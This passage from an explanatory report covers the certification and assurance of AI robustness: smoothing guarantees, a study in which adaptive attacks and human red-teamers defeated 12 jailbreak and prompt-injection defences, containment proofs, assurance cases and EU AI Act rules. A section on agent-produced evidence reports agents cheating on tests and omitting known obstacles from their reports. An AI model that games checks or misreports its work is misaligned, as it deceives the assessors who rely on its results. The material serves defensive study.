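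0.9⁶ × 97% = 51.5%

and with seven the guarantee fails. A similar calculation shows that the label also survives any six deletions or replacements.

In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) delete a larger share of longer texts, because a long review may still be clear after losing 90% of its text, while a short message would have almost nothing left to classify. They tested this on restaurant and film reviews, spam and unreliable news, calculating each guarantee from 4,000 partly deleted copies of the text. The guarantees covered over 50% more edits on average than those of earlier methods, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

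The reported growth in the median number of texts covered is up to 30 orders of magnitude, which may correspond to only about five more replaced tokens. For a 200-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000, allowing seven replaced tokens instead of six multiplies the number of texts by more than a million.

In the example, the guarantee means that a spammer can't get this email through by changing six tokens, unless the sample was misleading, which is unlikely. It doesn't cover an email rewritten from scratch. It can also guarantee a wrong answer. Inserting "not" into a favourable review can reverse its meaning, but this is a single edit, so the classifier is guaranteed to still call the review favourable. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that counting edits is only a stand-in for comparing meanings.

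Guarantees that involve no sampling are weaker. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, calculate how much changing one character can reduce the correct label's lead over the other labels. If the lead is 2.5 and each change can reduce it by at most 1, the label survives any two changes. The check takes just one run of the classifier. On a set of news articles, their small classifier gave the correct label, and provably kept it after any one-character change, for 38.80% of the texts. For two changes, the figure was 13.93%.

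A language model can also serve as the classifier, for example to detect harmful requests. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, smoothed a detector based on GPT-4o and could guarantee its verdict against 2.02 replaced tokens on average. For a detector based on Llama-3-8B, the average was 6.41 when changes were confined to a region at the end of the request. A user who rephrases a request will usually change more tokens than that. Still, the results show that smoothing works on large models, as long as the output is a simple verdict.

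### Copies of a transformer's parts

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) works with whole language models, but its results are measurements on a few prompts. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which performs attention and some ordinary layer calculations. BlockCert copies a block's weights into a simple, explicit format, runs the copy and the original on the same prompts, and records how far their outputs differ. Andric calls this record a certificate, though no authority issues it. The record includes hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the files, so another person can check that they have the same weights and repeat the measurement.

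To pass, a block's copy must, among other things, produce output within 0.01 of the original's for at least 94% of the tokens. Andric tested the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama on ten prompts with 251 tokens in total. A complete model assembled from the copies predicted this text as well as the original did. This is not very surprising, because the two models have the same weights.

BlockCert also includes a theorem, checked in the proof assistant Lean, about how errors build up. If two blocks each have an error of at most 0.01, and the second can magnify differences in its input threefold, the total error is at most 0.01 × 3 + 0.01 = 0.04. The theorem requires limits that hold for every input, but the measured errors come from the test prompts. The magnification limits are extremely loose, between about 160,000 and 600,000 for the five blocks listed. If all 22 blocks had a limit of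 200,000, an error in the first could in theory grow by a factor of about 10¹¹¹, although the largest difference Andric observed in the assembled model was about 2.

A user could read such a record as meaning that the copy behaved almost exactly like the original on the ten prompts tested. It doesn't cover the user's own prompt or show whether the original gives good answers. In a separate test, TinyLlama refused none of 12 harmful requests at first and three after Andric weakened part of one block. BlockCert can document that edit accurately, but the edited model still fails to refuse most of them. The records would be more useful for provenance, because an assessor could use them to confirm which model someone tested.

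### Defences that passed fixed tests

Without proofs, developers of language models rely mainly on testing, often trying a defence only against a fixed list of known attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published a study of 12 defences. Some aimed to stop users from getting harmful answers, and others aimed to stop outsiders from planting instructions in material that an agent reads. The defences included special instructions to the model, extra training, separate filters and checks that depend on a secret.

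The researchers adapted several automated attack methods to the defences, choosing for each defence the one that seemed most likely to work. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to get past the defences. They checked the successful attacks by hand because automated judges can be fooled.

The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a fixed list but more than 95% of the adapted attacks. Three of four filters failed over 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. On a selection of the tests, one automated method succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all cases.

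The comparison slightly favours people over the program, because a case counted as a success if any participant solved it. The defences also faced different tests, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. But a near-zero success rate on a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. Even a failed automated search is weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier, because the study found automated attacks on text less reliable than projected gradient descent on images. Automated attacks have probably improved since then.

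### Permissions that hold whatever the model writes

Even if attackers can make a model write almost anything, a developer can still limit what its output does. Suppose an office assistant can read a user's inbox and send emails. The model only proposes an action, such as "send this text to this address", and an ordinary program checks the action before carrying it out. If that program allows only addresses in the company directory, the assistant can't email an outsider, whatever the model writes.

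*Containment Verification* (2026) sets out how to prove properties that users can easily understand, such as that an assistant will not email anyone outside the company. The proof would show that the system starts in a state that obeys this rule, and that every action the program allows leaves it in such a state. The proof allows the model to output anything, so it doesn't involve the model's weights and is no harder for a larger model.

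The guarantee covers only rules about defined actions, their details and the recorded state of the system, so an email giving a colleague invented sales figures would pass. The proof applies to a formal description of the software, not the running Python code, and it leaves out timing, hardware and side-channel leaks. The paper therefore also recommends isolating the agent from other systems.

A proof can also succeed because the rule applies to nothing. "The user approves every email to an outsider" is trivially true in a formal description that contains no emails to outsiders, even if the real program sends them. *Containment Verification* reports a failure of this general kind, in which the proof passed its checks although nothing monitored safety while the software ran. Someone has to confirm that each part of the rule applies to something.

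Permissions also block useful work. The office assistant can't email a reply to a customer, because customers are outsiders too. The developer could let the user approve such emails, but someone who approves 50 a day may stop reading them. This problem is worst for agents with very general tools. If one of the permitted actions is "run this command", a rule about actions excludes very little, so the developer has to replace that action with many narrow ones and will probably leave out some that users need.

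Writing proofs for formal verification used to take scarce specialists a lot of time. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) expects AI coding agents to make formal verification of security properties cheaper and more widely usable, but adds that verification can't remove every risk. Its research agenda ranks this work ninth in importance.

### Can anyone guarantee a general AI system?

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof from an agent's permissions to its effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), the main paper in favour, calls for three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model doesn't have to be complete. Where effects are uncertain, it can include more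 outcomes than are really possible, much as a neural network verifier uses bounds wider than the network's true range of outputs.

For the office assistant, the world model only has to describe emails and a directory. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that the approach fails in the physical world because physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. It adds that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough for strong guarantees. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar point about biology, where a proof would require quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art. The speaker favours using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

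Other critics use mathematics to argue that a full guarantee is impossible. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws on the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever deletes a certain file. If we take a program that leaves the file alone and add an instruction at the end that deletes it, the new program deletes the file exactly when the original one finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

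This rules out a checker that gives a correct yes-or-no answer for every program. Verifiers already avoid the problem by sometimes answering "unknown". A developer also needs an answer for only one program, and can design that program to be easy to verify, for example by putting a permission check in front of the delete instruction. The paper responds that a system that can be certified in this way is no longer general, but it counts a system as general only if the system can modify itself without limit. An agent with frozen weights and fixed permissions doesn't meet that definition but could still do a great deal of useful work.

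*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes a limit on verification that more computing power can't remove. For any fixed set of proof rules, some individual cases contain too much information for the rules to settle. The limit matters less if developers can choose simpler systems or prove a simple property of a complicated one.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, trust as the assumption that the system is safe, and AGI as a system that always matches or exceeds human ability. They prove that these are incompatible. The sentence "this system will never claim that this sentence is true" illustrates how such a conflict can arise. Claiming it would make it false, so a safe system never claims it, and the sentence is therefore true.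 A person who trusts the system can work this out and say so, but the system can't say so and remain safe. The definitions are so strict that failing on one such puzzle is enough to keep a system from counting as AGI, although few users would mind that failure.

The practical objection is therefore harder to answer than the mathematical ones. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) accepts that current methods can't give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave, but recommends continuing the work. AI may make the proofs much easier to produce, but a proof based on a wrong world model is still wrong. For a warehouse robot, the model might assume that nobody moves faster than three metres per second. Someone could check that by filming the warehouse for a month, but it is much less clear how to check a model of what people will do with a chatbot's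 advice.

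## Assembling the evidence, judging it by machine and renewing it

By this point a developer has several results, such as proofs about some images, a failure rate from random tests and a comparison between two computers. No single result is enough to justify certifying the system. An assurance case sets out step by step how the results together support certification, so that a reviewer can look for weak steps.

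### A case for a runway detector

Suppose an aircraft has a camera and a neural network that finds the runway. The developer's top claim is that on daytime approaches to a list of airports, the detector misses the runway on at most one approach in 1,000, even if the camera shakes or the light changes. Four smaller claims support it:

| | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | The specification's limits on blur and brightness cover what the camera meets in flight | Measurements from a vibrating table and test flights |
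| B | Disturbances within those limits don't make the network miss a runway it would otherwise find | Replayable proofs for 1,000 test images |
| C | With a steady camera and normal light, the network misses the runway on at most one approach in 1,000 | 3,000 recorded approaches without a miss |
| D | The aircraft's computer gives the same answers as the network that the developer tested | Matching file hashes, and the same images run on both computers |

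The case also needs to link these claims to the top one by stating that if A, B, C and D are all true, the detector meets its target. Writers often leave this statement out because it seems obvious, but it is false if the detector can miss a runway in a way that none of the four claims covers.

Suppose a reviewer suspects that the developer recorded all 3,000 approaches between May and September. The winter sun is lower and can shine straight into the camera, so the recordings would provide little evidence about December. The reviewer attaches this doubt to claim C as a defeater, which is a doubt that would invalidate a step in the argument if true. The dates on the recordings will show whether the reviewer is right. If so, the developer has to record winter approaches or limit the top claim to summer. If the recordings cover the whole year, the doubt fails, but it stays in the case with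 its answer because the next reviewer may well raise it again.

### What CLARISSA checks

CLARISSA, a project in DARPA's programme to automate the assessment of software evidence, provides a method and tools for building such cases. It follows an approach that *Assurance 2.0* (2020) introduced, in which authors record their doubts in the case and use them to assess confidence in it.

Varadarajan and colleagues allow only five kinds of step. An author can replace a vague claim with a measurable one, replace a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, split a claim into parts, calculate one value from others, or attach evidence. Every step needs a side-claim explaining why it is valid, like the statement that joins A to D. When attaching evidence, the author must also separate what somebody measured from what is useful to the argument. For claim B, the measured fact is that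 a verifier completed 1,000 proofs. The useful claim is that disturbances don't matter on other images either, and a reviewer should check carefully whether the proofs support it.

Authors can reuse parts of an argument that experts have already examined. CLARISSA calls these parts theories. A theory about failure rates might require the number of tests, the method of choosing them and a log of every attempt. When an author applies it to claim C, the tool creates a slot for each item and adds the usual doubts, such as whether the sample resembles real use.

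A program then checks the structure. It reports claims without evidence, steps without a side-claim and doubts that nobody has resolved. It also works out how an open doubt affects the rest of the case. While the question about winter is open, claim C and the top claim are both unsupported, rather than true or false.

Checking the content of the claims is harder because people write them in ordinary language. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) label each claim's object, property and environment. In the claim "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", about an open-source drone autopilot, the object is "ArduCopter software", the property is "fit for purpose" and the environment is "intended environment". Their tool turns the labelled case into logical rules, and a reasoning program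 checks whether the top claim follows. If it doesn't, the program can show why.

People can add their own rules. One rule for the drone requires every assessment to be complete, and the program found that the case didn't record the security assessment as complete. Other rules forbid contradictions, such as claiming both that a system has no vulnerabilities and that it has residual security risks. Once someone has written the rules, the program can apply them to every later version of the case with almost no extra effort.

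These checks depend on the labels, which authors entered largely by hand in 2024 because language models could give only limited help. The author of the runway case might give claim B the property "robust", meaning that small changes in blur and brightness make no difference, but elsewhere use "robust" to mean that the detector works in snow. The program would then match the two labels and let one claim support the other. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that this fallacy, called equivocation, can survive even if every step uses only the simplest rules of logic. A circular argument can survive too, if a premise assumes the conclusion in different words.

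A program also can't detect that a topic is missing unless someone has told it to expect that topic. Murugesan and colleagues use the example of a student, Tim, who offers to drive a teenager to a football game. The safety case covers Tim's licence and accident record but not the condition of his car. The teenager's father might notice the gap, but a program would detect it only if someone had written a rule that a safe journey requires a car in good condition.

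CLARISSA's developers therefore leave the verdict to human evaluators. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who tried the tools on avionics and nuclear cases, but they don't say how many faults the tools found or missed.

### How the doubts add up

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the claims A to D and certain of the side-claim that joins them. If the four claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is

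0.95⁴ = 81%

The claims may not be independent. Wrong labels in the test images, for example, could undermine both B and C. But the assessor can still calculate a lower limit on confidence in the top claim by adding up the doubts. Each of the four claims has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 20%, and it reaches 20% only if no two are ever false together. Confidence in the top claim is therefore at least 80%, however the claims depend on each other. Varadarajan and colleagues prefer this rule, which they call the sum of doubts, because it assumes little.

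The rule gives discouraging results for large cases. With 100 steps at 99% each, the doubts add up to 100% and the lower limit is zero. Even if the steps were independent, overall confidence would be only 37%. A lower limit of 95% would require 99.95% confidence in every step, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could justify that figure for a claim such as A. CLARISSA uses the numbers mainly to decide where more evidence is worth the money, and judges separately whether the argument is sound.

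The assessor also has to decide how much each piece of evidence contributes. One of CLARISSA's measures compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. For example, an attack program might search for a counterexample and find none. If the program would have found an existing counterexample 99 times in 100, a failed search is 100 times as likely when no counterexample exists as when one does, and the result raises an assessor's confidence from 50% to 99%. If the program would have found one only 4 times in 100, the ratio is 1.04 and confidence rises from 50% to 51%. An assessor who was already 95% sure would still be about 95% sure after the weaker search, so high final confidence doesn't show that the evidence was strong.

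Additional evidence helps most if it would be unlikely were the claim false. Agreement between α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT added so little on the networks where both had the average-pooling bug because the bug could lead both tools to the same wrong result.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that the method doesn't explain where the probabilities should come from or what threshold is high enough. It tests a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, which play roles such as economist or futurist and revise their estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of a human forecasting community. But all 50 members are the same model, so they probably share blind spots, and their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people.

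Some practitioners count doubts instead of using probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which a case with 19 of its 20 recorded doubts resolved scores "19 out of 20". The score is easy to understand, but an author can inflate it by adding trivial doubts and resolving them.

This arithmetic does not account for a step that is missing from the case. Suppose nobody considered whether the aircraft's computer delivers its answers in time. Claim D is that the answers match those in the tests, but a correct answer is useless if it arrives after landing. If there is only a 60% chance that the computer is fast enough when it gets hot, the true lower limit on confidence is 40%, but the assessor's calculation still gives 80%.

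The assessor could allow for this by treating the side-claim as uncertain too. If the chance that something is missing is put at 5%, the lower limit falls to 75%. This is more honest than assuming certainty, but the 5% is a guess about things nobody has thought of. It is more useful to ask an engineer from another project to spend a day looking for missing claims.

### AI reviewers

Real safety cases are much larger than the example. One for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). Conventional tools can check the structure of such a case, but *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) finds that they give limited help with its content and evidence. A language model can at least read the whole case.

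Certification companies have started to sell reviews of this kind. LeMagIT's *Bureau Veritas lance un service d’audit propulsé par des agents IA* reports that in April 2026 the French company Bureau Veritas presented a service in which AI agents assess a customer's chatbot against the EU's AI Act. The agents carry out a preliminary audit, examine documents, support an on-site audit and run tests. The customer gets a report on eight topics, including robustness. Bureau Veritas adapted the system for its auditors from a framework by Amazon's cloud division. The system also advises customers on how to comply, so in a repeat audit the agents may be judging the results of their own advice.

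LeMagIT gives no figure for how often the agents' findings are right, and Bureau Veritas does not seem to have published one. The company could measure this by giving human auditors the same files and comparing the verdicts. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) similarly compares language models' judgements of compliance with the AI Act against those of legal experts.

Yu and colleagues came closest to testing machine review of assurance cases. They used four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, to produce 960 reviews of four cases from medicine, cars and computing. The reviews were often helpful. DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the case for an infusion pump gave no evidence for its claim to prevent overdoses, and suggested what evidence to add. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged the same gap but also reported one under a second claim, which did have evidence, apparently because the two claims had the same number.

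The models' average ratings were similar, mostly around 3 on a five-point scale, but they agreed on individual cases about as often as they would by chance. Sometimes they missed every claim that the authors had marked as unfinished. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do much better. Still, there is little reason to use a language model for that task, because an ordinary program can list every unfinished claim in a fraction of a second. AI reviewers are more useful for questions that a program can't answer, such as whether "robust" means the same thing on page 12 and page 340.

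### Judging research and judging evidence

Judging whether the tests were worth running is harder, and there is no reference answer to check the judgment against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models make a similar judgment by asking them which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing.

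To produce the human answers, ten researchers scored 135 proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed with colleagues only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only judgements that a researcher was strongly confident in after discussion, which raised agreement to 68%. They also kept only pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score and limited how often any proposal could appear, which produced the final 92 pairs and the 77%.

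Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. An AI reviewer with the same bias might approve evidence because it matches the wording of a requirement, without checking whether the requirement itself is sound.

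Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents at the time. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the results can't rank the models. They also give no clear sign that this kind of judgement improves with general ability.

Judging evidence is only partly like this. An assessor who asks whether 3,000 summer approaches are a sensible test is making much the same judgement as a researcher who asks whether an experiment will be informative. But much of an assessor's work is checking records, such as whether the log shows 3,000 approaches, and AI does far better on such questions. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) used AI judges to score work on the analysis of brain scans, mostly on whether it was properly supported. People who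 checked 272 of the scores by hand agreed with 96% of them, and the 11 disagreements were all about how severe a fault was. The checkers apparently knew the AI's verdicts, which may have raised agreement a little.

It therefore seems reasonable to let AI check evidence against records, but to treat its opinion of a test's value as a suggestion. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a tool that works roughly this way. It uses fixed checks and a language model to look for errors in tests of AI agents, then passes its findings and the supporting evidence to an expert.

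TASTE also gives reason to doubt human assessors, because experienced researchers who worked alone agreed little more often than if they had tossed coins. DARPA complained that verdicts on software depend on the evaluator, and evaluators of robustness evidence may be no more consistent. If so, asking two of them to discuss a case before they give a verdict would be an easy improvement.

### When an agent reports a pass

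AI agents also produce evidence. A developer might ask one to run 1,000 robustness tests overnight and report the results. The agent could run them all properly, or it could find a way to mark them as passed without doing so.

The security company Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of cases, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 also cheated in 11% of cases on the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, the lowest rate of any model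 on that test.

Even the lowest rate matters for certification. If each of the 1,000 tests offered a shortcut and the agent took it 0.8% of the time, eight of the reported passes would be false. An assessor who reran 50 randomly chosen tests would have only about a one in three chance of including any of the eight. The agent's summary might not reveal them either. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

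A program can rerun all 1,000 tests if the agent has to hand over the exact weights, images, random numbers and software versions. Checking a counterexample takes only one run of the network, and a small checker can replay a proof if the verifier recorded it. The agent must not be able to change the checker, the specification or the test images, or it could make a false pass replay correctly.

Where a full rerun is impossible, a reviewer should at least see what the agent did as well as what it reported. *RealClawBench* (2026) compared AI auditors' assessments of agents' work with human judgements. An auditor that saw only the final output had a 21.0% rate of wrongly accepting work as done and a 64.9% rate of wrongly rejecting finished work. With records of the agent's actions and the results of automatic checks, these rates fell to 4.2% and 12.3%. The US standards agency NIST also reviewed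 records, using an AI tool to search agents' transcripts for cheating. NIST had people confirm every successful case it reported, but warns that the tool may have missed others.

### Renewing the evidence

An assurance case describes the system as it was at the time of writing. ETSI, a European standards organisation, has published TS 104 008, a specification for keeping the assessment of an AI system up to date. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* explains how the specification works.

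The provider of the AI system first collects the requirements that laws, standards and customers place on the system, and turns them into measurements with thresholds. For the runway detector, these might be the share of test images with a proof and the number of missed runways per 1,000 approaches. Software then collects the measurements, compares them with the thresholds, updates the system's status and links each finding to its evidence. If a measurement misses its threshold, a named person is responsible for fixing the problem, and the next cycle checks whether the fix worked.

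A new cycle can start on a fixed date or after an event, such as an update to the model, a change in the incoming data or an unusual drop in performance. The provider can review the results itself or give outside auditors access to them. Certification bodies can use the same stream of evidence, so a certificate could reflect the system's current performance rather than its performance a year ago.

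The cycle is limited by its measurements. If nobody chose to measure performance in low sun, the status will stay green all winter even if the system performs badly in that light. Some measurements also need a correct answer to compare with, which a system in service usually lacks. The runway detector is an exception, because the aircraft's recorded position and a map of the airport show afterwards where the runway was in each picture.

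### What survives retraining

Retraining affects each part of the runway case differently. The measurements behind claim A don't involve the network, so they stay valid until someone moves the camera. The developer has to run the 3,000 approaches behind claim C through the new network, and they are no longer a fair test if any of them were used for retraining. The developer also has to repeat the comparison behind claim D, but that takes little work. Running the new network on old counterexamples takes seconds and shows whether it still makes the old mistakes.

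The proofs behind claim B are the most expensive to replace. Sometimes they can be reused. The small network from the chapter on verifiers computes

y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5)

for x between −1 and 1. Its output never exceeds 0.5 and has to stay below 0.6, so there is 0.1 to spare. Suppose that retraining changes it slightly, to

y = 1.02 ReLU(x) − 1.96 ReLU(x − 0.5)

The new output exceeds the old one by 0.02 ReLU(x) + 0.04 ReLU(x − 0.5). The two units output at most 1 and 0.5, so the difference is at most 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. The new output therefore can't exceed 0.54, so the requirement still holds and no new search is needed.

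A larger change uses up the margin. If the new weights are 1.1 and 1.8, the same calculation allows the output to grow by 0.2, to 0.7, which proves nothing. But the verifier can still reuse part of the old work. The original proof split the problem at x = 0. When x is below 0, both units are off and the output is 0, as before. When x is above 0, the first unit outputs x, and the verifier only has to find a new slope α for the line below the second unit:

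y ≤ 1.1x − 1.8α(x − 0.5)

With α = 11/18, x cancels out and the limit is 0.55. This is below 0.6, so the requirement holds again, and the verifier didn't have to find a place to split.

In a large network, finding good splits can take most of the time, so a saved list is a valuable starting point. If the developer changes only the last layer, the limits for all earlier layers also stay valid. But if the developer retrains the network from scratch, its hidden units will probably do different things, and the old splits are unlikely to help. A developer who expects frequent updates therefore has a reason to keep them small. Every update requires a new proof about the new weights, which a checker should replay like any other. Whether the retrained model also needs a new certificate is a legal question.

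### Inputs outside the tested range

Sometimes operating conditions change while the model stays the same. The case for the runway detector covers daytime approaches to certain airports, with limited blur and brightness. The aircraft needs a way to detect when it has left those conditions.

Part of this needs no machine learning. An ordinary program can calculate the sun's height and direction from the time and the aircraft's position, then compare them with the range in the test recordings. If the developer never tested the detector with the sun in front of the aircraft and less than 10 degrees above the horizon, the program can warn the crew not to rely on it in those conditions.

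Other changes are harder to list in advance, such as an insect on the lens or new markings on the runway. A monitor can score how unusual each picture looks compared with the training images. The developer can set it to raise an alarm whenever a score exceeds the 990th-lowest score from a set of 999 ordinary pictures. By the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, the monitor will then give a false alarm on at most about 1% of ordinary pictures.

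That is still too many, because a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would raise about 18 false alarms a minute. The developer could count an alarm only if it lasts for a full second. This would help only to a limited extent, because pictures taken a moment apart look alike and false alarms tend to come in runs. It would also delay warnings to the crew by a second.

A monitor that flags unusual pictures can flag some that the network classifies correctly and miss ordinary-looking ones that it gets wrong. It may well miss adversarial examples in particular, because they differ so little from normal images. If the top claim relies on the monitor, the monitor needs its own claim and evidence, including tests on the kinds of picture it should catch.

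Alarms are also a good trigger for reassessment. If they become more frequent at one airport, something there has probably changed, and the saved pictures will help people find out what. Once someone has marked the runway in those pictures, the developer can use some of them for retraining and keep the rest for testing.

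## Who certifies, and on what evidence

Whether a retrained model needs a new certificate depends on the law that covers the product. That law also determines whether the developer, a company the developer pays, or a public authority judges the evidence. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, uses all three.

### What the AI Act requires

Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name. The strictest duties concern high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Systems that serve a purpose on a separate list, such as hiring or face recognition, are usually high-risk too.

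The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. It gives no number for that level. It also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but sets no deadline.

Article 15 also splits what researchers call robustness into two requirements. Its fourth paragraph covers errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, such as a dirty lens or a failing sensor. A system must be as resilient to these as possible, and a backup can help. The fifth paragraph, on cybersecurity, covers adversarial examples and tampering with the training data. A developer would therefore offer random tests in bad weather as evidence for the first requirement, and a failed search for adversarial examples by projected gradient descent as evidence for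 the second. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to reconcile the law's terms with those of machine learning research.

The division can affect what a provider has to show. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, confirms that products meeting the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general cybersecurity law, also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration under that law covers those requirements. If the declaration covers passwords and software updates but not adversarial examples, the product shouldn't automatically count as meeting the requirements on adversarial examples. An assessor would have to read the declaration to see what it covers.

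"Appropriate" is vague, but it excludes some evidence. Article 8 of the Act ties the requirements to the system's purpose and to the generally acknowledged state of the art. AutoAttack has been freely available since 2020, so a provider who tested an image classifier only with the one-step attack would have trouble defending that choice. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness the provider tested. A provider could report there that a network provably classifies 66% of test images correctly under any change of up to 2/255. The Act leaves it to whoever assesses the system to judge whether 66% is appropriate for the network's purpose.

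### Who carries out the assessment

Providers don't have to meet these requirements yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed purposes and August 2027 for products. The amendment postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later.

The table combines the new dates with the assessment rules in the European Commission's *Article 43* and in the amendment.

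| System | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | The provider, if it has applied harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that ranks job applicants | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that finds tumours in scans | A notified body, under the law on medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Person detector on a warehouse robot | Whoever the law on machinery provides for | 2 August 2028, through additions to that law |
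| Runway detector | The aviation authority | When aviation rules include them |

For face recognition, who may assess a system depends on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards with a special legal status. A provider that has applied them may assess itself or go to a notified body. If no such standard exists, or the provider has followed only part of one, it must go to a notified body. There is no harmonised standard on robustness yet. If that is still true in December 2027, providers of face recognition will probably have to use a notified body.

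A similar condition applies to some products. Existing law lets toy makers, for example, assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. They keep this option for toys that contain a high-risk AI system only if they also apply standards that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for such systems. Those requirements include robustness, so toy makers can't assess these toys themselves without a robustness standard.

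Public authorities are responsible for a few of the assessments. When the police or immigration services plan to use a face-recognition system that needs outside assessment, the authority that supervises the market acts as the notified body. The amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office responsibility for some systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If such a system needs outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which must pass the work to a notified body, a company that the provider pays directly.

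The warehouse robot has a different route because the amendment removed machinery from the products that the AI Act covers directly. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are machinery standards on AI, a robot maker can rely on the AI Act's standards, so it is waiting for the same document on robustness as everyone else.

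### When a change needs a new assessment

A provider needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count.

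This rule is probably the most useful one in the Act for automating certification. Suppose a developer states in the original file that it will retrain its classifier every three months without changing the specification. It will release a new version only if a checker accepts proofs for at least 950 of 1,000 test images and the failure rate on fresh images stays under a fixed limit. The notified body examines this plan once, and programs then test each version against it. A version that passes needs no new certificate.

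Authorities might not accept this for every kind of retraining. If a developer retrains a model in-house and sends it out as an update, the model doesn't obviously "continue to learn" in the sense of the exemption. The definition of a substantial modification is broader and should still help, because it excludes planned changes. But the plan has to be specific. If the developer writes only that it will retrain when necessary, the notified body has approved nothing that a program could check.

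Older systems get a more generous exemption. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the requirements start to apply, it can go on selling identical units without meeting them. The exemption ends if the provider significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

This gives providers a reason not to update old models. Suppose that in 2029 a manufacturer finds that its exempt detector misses people in low sun, and that retraining would fix it. If retraining counts as a significant change, the manufacturer would face a full assessment for fixing the weakness but not, under this rule, for leaving it in place. The amendment doesn't specify whether new weights in an unchanged architecture are a change of design. The Commission could remove much of the problem by stating in its guidance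 that a retrained model with a documented safety fix keeps its exemption.

### The standard on robustness

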